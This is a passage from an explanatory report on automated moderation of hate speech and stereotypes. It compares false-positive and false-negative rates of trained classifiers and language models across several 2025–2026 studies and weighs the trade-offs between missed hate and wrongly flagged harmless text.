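| AI flagged 99% of the ISIS and Al Qaida posts that Facebook removed before anyone saw them | Mark Zuckerberg, in 2018 | Company figure |
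| Automation spares moderators distress | EFF | Argument, without a figure |
| Automated moderation could become more accurate | EFF | Prediction |

The 99% figure describes how Facebook found the posts it removed, not how many of those posts were harmless or how many terrorist posts it missed.

GLAAD and EFF disagree about how much moderation can improve. GLAAD's Olson says that companies worth trillions of dollars could reduce both missed hate and wrongful suppression if they spent enough on it. EFF quotes the view that perfectly accurate moderation is "intrinsically impossible", so it emphasizes appeals. The counterspeech study gives Olson some support, since better instructions removed most of GPT-4's false positives while making it miss only slightly more hate. But most attempts to retrain classifiers reduced one type of error only by increasing the other.

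GLAAD and EFF also differ about the law. GLAAD wants careful regulation, developed with civil society. EFF asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation, even indirectly, and not to dictate design choices that favour or disfavour particular expression. A law that punished companies only for the abuse they missed would give them a reason to lower their thresholds for flagging posts, and harmless posts that name social groups would be among the first newly flagged.

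Appeals would have done little for the people Twitter's model affected unless Twitter had told them it was withholding their tweets from strangers. The regular audits that EFF called for are more useful for errors like these. Outsiders can test a service such as Perspective by sending it sentences, but only Twitter could compare its model's decisions with its own annotators' labels.

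## Language models as classifiers, 2024 to 2026

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026, and the sites that still use it need another way to screen comments. Many will probably turn to general language models. Large platforms are moving in a similar direction. Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use AI for more of its moderation, and staff criticised the change in the Guardian that November.

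The closure also affects research, as Hartmann and colleagues discuss in *Bye Bye Perspective API*. Jigsaw's unannounced updates already made old scores hard to reproduce. Once the service has closed, outsiders can't compare a new system with Perspective on texts that Perspective never scored.

### From a written policy to a label

A language model can classify text from a written definition, without thousands of labelled examples. The developer writes a prompt that contains the policy, the text to classify and the allowed labels. The model, which predicts how a text continues, then adds one of the labels. Developers often include a few labelled examples in the prompt. None of this changes the model's weights, so a site can revise its rules by editing the prompt instead of relabelling its data.

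A written policy could help a language model with "women and men" by stating that a text should be flagged only if it makes a claim about the group it names. The model has also learned from a vast amount of ordinary writing, in which the phrase appears in medical studies and attendance figures as well as in sexist jokes. The shortage of harmless examples that probably misled the trained detectors should therefore matter less.

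When a language model returns only a label, a site has no threshold to raise. Developers can ask the model to state its confidence, but the answer is more useful from some models than others. In September 2026, Wang and Song asked four models for a label, a confidence score and a short reason. GLM-5.3-Flash tended to give lower confidence scores when it was wrong. But MiniMax M3.1 Flash gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors, so having people check its low-confidence cases would have caught few of them.

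### The 2025 benchmark

Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, tested written policies on a large scale. They combined twelve English collections of hate speech, stereotypes and sentences about gender and jobs, with 46,781 texts in all. A text counted as biased if it targeted people on any of nine grounds, such as gender, race or religion. Here are some of the error rates, with each model's size in billions of weights (B):

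| Model | Examples in the prompt | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | none | 18% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | none | 69% | 11% |
| GLM-4, 9B | none | 77% | 9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | none | 69% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | none | 53% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | ten | 56% | 5% |
| DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on part of the benchmark | not applicable | 20% | 8% |

The four general models flagged more than half of the harmless texts. The paper's main measure, the F1 score, is a poor guide to this problem because most of the test texts were biased (about 74%, judging by the published error rates). A program that flagged every text would have an F1 of 85%, while the general models scored between 82% and 84% without examples in the prompt.

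Adding examples to the prompt mostly made the models flag more texts. Each prompt included the training texts most similar to the text being classified. About 70% of the collection was biased, so the prompts probably contained more biased examples than harmless ones.

These false positive rates would overstate the rates for everyday comments, because many of the harmless texts were difficult. In one, the writer complains that people "think every black person is a criminal", and in another, the writer uses a slur in a friendly reply. The models also date from 2024. Still, DeBERTa flagged far fewer of the same harmless texts, although it had the advantage of training on similar material.

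DeBERTa was also much faster than the large models. The 70B Llama took about half a second per text, while a small trained model took 13 milliseconds. If each copy of a model classified one text at a time, Perspective's peak load of 500 million requests a day would require about 3,200 copies of the large model running around the clock, or 75 of the small one.

Llama Guard, which Meta trained to screen what people ask chatbots and what chatbots answer, had the lowest false positive rate in the table. The F1 scores for individual collections, with ten examples in the prompt, show why that is misleading:

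| Collection | Content | Llama Guard 3, 8B | Llama 3.1, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | hate speech | 90.13 | 91.51 |
| ToxiGen | machine-written toxic text | 84.06 | 82.23 |
| StereoSet | stereotypes | 35.93 | 75.75 |
| BEC-Pro | gender and jobs | 0.00 | 91.51 |

An F1 of 0 means that Llama Guard correctly flagged none of the biased sentences in BEC-Pro. Its rules on hate cover slurs, hateful sentiments and calls for discrimination, and a sentence that links women to certain jobs contains none of these, so the score hardly indicates a malfunction. But a site that used Llama Guard to detect stereotypes would see few false positives mainly because it flagged so little, as with SiftNinja on HateCheck.

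The benchmark includes texts that target people on two grounds at once, such as gender and race. It has no separate results for texts that name two groups of the same kind, like "women and men".

### Neutral sentences and anti-stereotypes

A stereotype detector has to distinguish a generalisation about a group from an ordinary statement that mentions the group. Shejole and Bhattacharyya (2025) write in *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* that older datasets gave detectors little chance to learn this because they lacked neutral sentences that name a group. One detector trained on such data labelled both "Man went to the mosque" and "Humans eat food" as stereotypes, so it seems to have had trouble with plain statements in general.

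Shejole and Bhattacharyya's collection, StereoDetect, describes a stereotype by four parts: a group, a relation, an attribute, and the society where people hold the belief. In "Women drive worse than men", the group is women, the relation is "drive" and the attribute is "worse than men". An anti-stereotype has the same structure but makes a generalisation that people in that society do not expect, such as "Football players are weak". "Women and men attended the meeting" would count as neutral.

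Shejole and Bhattacharyya made neutral sentences that name a group by taking facts from Wikipedia and having GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, turn each one into a false statement that was not a generalisation. They then trained several models on the collection. The best was Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, which had F1 scores of 90% for both stereotypes and anti-stereotypes. Its average over all labels was 95%, which implies an average of about 98% for the other labels, including the neutral sentences.

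That is encouraging, but the neutral sentences may have been easy to recognise by their style. They cover topics such as currencies, the origins of religions and official salary figures, so they may have the same weakness as the Wikipedia passages in Dixon and colleagues' repair.

Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that used only a prompt did much worse, with F1 scores no higher than 57% for stereotypes and 45% for anti-stereotypes. They often confused anti-stereotypes with stereotypes or neutral statements, so they seem to have had difficulty identifying what a sentence claimed, even when they detected that it was about a group.

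### Asking about the wording

*Detecting Linguistic Indicators for Stereotype Assessment with Large Language Models* (Görge, Mock and Allende-Cid, 2025) describes the method most relevant to comparison cues, which breaks the decision into small questions. The method draws on research on how people express stereotypes. A typical stereotype refers to a whole group with a noun and gives it a lasting trait, as in "Women can't drive in the rain".

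One method uses a language model to identify which group a sentence names, whether it refers to particular people or the group in general, and whether it describes a single event or a lasting trait. A linear regression then turns the answers into a score, using weights from a study in which people ranked stereotypes by strength. The language model does not classify the sentence as a stereotype itself, which should reduce the effect of its own biases.

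All the test sentences in this first paper contained stereotypes, so the paper has no false positive rate. The score also does not depend on which trait a sentence ascribes to a group. "Men get hungry when they work hard" and "Women don't know how to drive" both scored 0.629 because each ascribes a lasting trait to a whole sex.

In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (December 2025), Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues built the method into a pipeline that removes stereotypes from training data for language models. First, a small model looks for possible stereotypes in sentences that contain a group word. Then a larger model answers the questions about wording, and the pipeline removes sentences that score above a threshold. The team also added a question about whether the trait is negative, neutral or positive.

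The table applies both steps to three sentences. The answers follow from the published instructions, not from running the models. The last row gives the scores of sentences with the same answers in the first paper:

| Question | Women and men attended | Women drive worse than men | Women are paid worse than men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: does it name a group? | yes | yes | yes |
| Step 1: is it a belief about the group or a fact? | fact | belief | fact |
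| Step 1: does it ascribe a behaviour or trait to the group? | no | yes | no |
| Step 1: possible stereotype? | no | yes | no |
| Step 2: particular people or the group in general? | particular people | general | general |
| Step 2: event, lasting trait or other? | event | lasting trait | other |
| Score | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Only the sentence about driving should reach the second step. The sentence about pay is the more impressive case because the questions distinguish it from the insult about driving, which a classifier that adds up word weights could not do.

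The models could still make several kinds of error. If the larger model classified "women and men" as the two sexes in general, the first sentence would score 0.59, close to the insult's score. In the first paper, Llama 3.3's labels matched the human annotators' in 87% of cases for "particular" or "general" and in 76% for "event", "trait" or "other". The December version spreads the scores over a wider range, which makes them easier to read but doesn't correct wrong labels.

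Under the instructions, both models must also name only the most important group if a sentence has more than one. This rule might keep "Women and men attended" from being flagged, because the questions would then concern only women or only men. The rule is less suitable for claims about differences between the sexes, such as the one about brains "wired different" in *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, because they make little sense with one group removed.

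One of the worked examples in the first step's prompt compares women with men. It is a sentence about women in science "fighting harder than their male peers just to do their work". The prompt labels the sentence a stereotype, although it describes a disadvantage, much like the sentence about pay. A model that follows this example might flag the sentence about pay too.

### What the second step gained

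To test the pipeline on real text, Görge and colleagues labelled 134 sentences from news articles, web pages and Wikipedia. Accuracy rose from 68.7% with the first step alone to 79.9% with both. The published averages also imply how many errors of each kind there were:

| | First step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 68.7% | 79.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of 104 sentences without a stereotype | 38 | 15 |
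| Missed, of 30 sentences with a stereotype | 4 | 12 |

The second step removed 23 false positives but missed 8 more stereotypes. Accuracy rose because the sample had far more sentences without stereotypes than with them. If both kinds of sentence count equally, the share classified correctly fell from 75.1% to 72.8%. Flagging nothing would have given an accuracy of 78%. The team also chose the threshold that worked best on these same 134 sentences, so the pipeline would probably do a little worse on new ones.

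The sentences were harder than average because the team had picked many that four models disagreed on. Accuracy was also low for other systems, at 67% for Perspective and 69% for Llama Guard. A trained stereotype detector scored 93% on StereoSet's simple sentences but only 58% on these. This drop is a good reason to distrust results from artificial sentences alone.

The team then ran the pipeline on 555,767 sentences with words for gender, age or religion. The first step flagged 6.6% of them and the second kept 2.8% for removal. One sentence wrongly marked for removal was "he's a muslim somali immigrant", which is very similar to the self-descriptions that people tested on Perspective in 2017. Another reported a study of how satisfied women were with genetically similar and dissimilar men. It names both sexes, but the comparison it makes is between two groups of women.

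Görge and colleagues consider the high false positive rate acceptable for cleaning training data, where losing some harmless sentences does little damage. They also count a sentence that only quotes a stereotype as containing one, because repeating a stereotype can spread it. Moderators of a comment section could not adopt either choice so easily, because people who answer sexism often have to quote it.

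### The same sentence about different groups

A site can write a policy that names every group it wants to protect. Wang and Song tested whether language models then treat the groups alike, using the 421 sentence frames that HateCheck has for all seven of its groups. Changing the group changed Hy4 Preview's verdict in 10.5% of the hateful frames, DeepSeek Flash's in 6.2%, GLM's in 2.2% and MiniMax's in 0.9%.

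Most of the clear differences concerned women. Hy4 and DeepSeek both labelled "I have so much disdain for these women" not hateful and described it as personal dislike or disdain. When "trans people" replaced "women", both models labelled the sentence hate speech against a protected group. In 30 frames, Hy4 missed the hateful sentence about women but caught the same sentence about other groups. In 22 of these, it described the sentence about women as personal or as not targeting a group, but cited protected status for at least one other group.

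The reason a model gives for a label is also generated text and may not be what caused the label. Even without it, the labels show that the model applied two standards to the same wording. It is less clear which label is wrong. HateCheck counts both sentences as hateful, but "these women" could mean three particular women who were rude to the writer, and someone could argue that the model was right about them and too strict about "these trans people".

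Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex among the protected characteristics but doesn't mention immigration status. Hy4's extra misses for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, but both changes were small enough to be due to chance. Hy4's extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and in some cases its output cited the omission of immigration status as the reason. Leaving a group out of a written policy can therefore change the results more than including it does.

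The errors are far less common than they were. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, while one of the BERT models that Röttger and colleagues tested must have missed at least 178. All four models in the newer study come from Chinese developers, so the gap may differ in American or European models.

### Correcting scores at the time of use

If a model's score for a sentence depends on which group the sentence names, a site could try to correct the score before acting on it. *When to Invoke* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this without retraining the model. The method replaces the group with several others and has the model score every version. If the scores differ too much, the method prompts the model again, with instructions to judge the wording regardless of the group and to keep the scores within 0.02 of each other.

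In the paper's example, a sentence scores 0.88 when it names Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. After the correction, the scores are 0.72, 0.71 and 0.73.

To decide when to correct, the method calculates a risk:

R = 0.5 × min(v, 0.25) / 0.25 + 0.5 × e

Here v is the variance of the scores for this sentence. The effect of naming a group also varies from sentence to sentence, and e is that variance averaged over the groups. The correction starts if R is at least 0.35.

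The paper's example would almost certainly not reach that limit. The variance of 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 is about 0.006, which adds only 0.013 to R, so e would need to be about 0.67 to make up the rest. This is close to impossible in practice, because naming a group would have to raise the score by almost 1 in some sentences and lower it by almost 1 in others. The team's program may differ from the printed formula.

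Ren and colleagues report smaller differences between groups on three collections of implicit hate speech. But the second prompt instructs the model to give nearly equal scores, so the smaller differences mainly show that the model followed that instruction and don't show that the new scores are more accurate. Like the false positive equality difference, the method would not detect a problem if a model gave "Women and men attended" and "Muslims and Christians attended" the same high score.

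The method seems better suited to the errors in Wang and Song's study. If a model flags the versions of a sentence about six groups but not the version about women, comparing them shows which result differs. The method requires a separate query for every group, plus another if the correction starts.

### Has over-flagging fallen?

Classifiers now wrongly flag far fewer short, plain sentences as hate speech. In tests in 2020 and 2021, Perspective flagged 46% of HateCheck's positive statements about groups. The false positive and false negative rates of Wang and Song's four models add up to between 7% and 9% on all of HateCheck, so none can have flagged more than about 9% of its harmless sentences. However, HateCheck has been public for years, so its sentences may be in the models' training data. Proebsting and colleagues' audit, which used longer and messier texts, still found extra false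 flags for several groups.

Some of the remaining errors now involve harder kinds of speech rather than the names of groups. MiniMax flagged 27 of the 173 replies that quote hate to oppose it, or 16%, compared with 84% for Perspective. All four models also tended to label personal abuse such as "You are human garbage" as hate speech although it targets no protected group, an error that would not matter on a site that bans all abuse.

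Stereotype detection has shown no comparable improvement. The general models in the 2025 benchmark flagged most of the harmless texts, and the pipeline's second step reduced false flags but missed more stereotypes. Newer models may do better, but the 2026 study that found low error rates tested hate speech, not stereotypes. "Women and men attended the meeting" is easy to classify for a model that follows the instructions, but none of these studies reports results for sentences like it.
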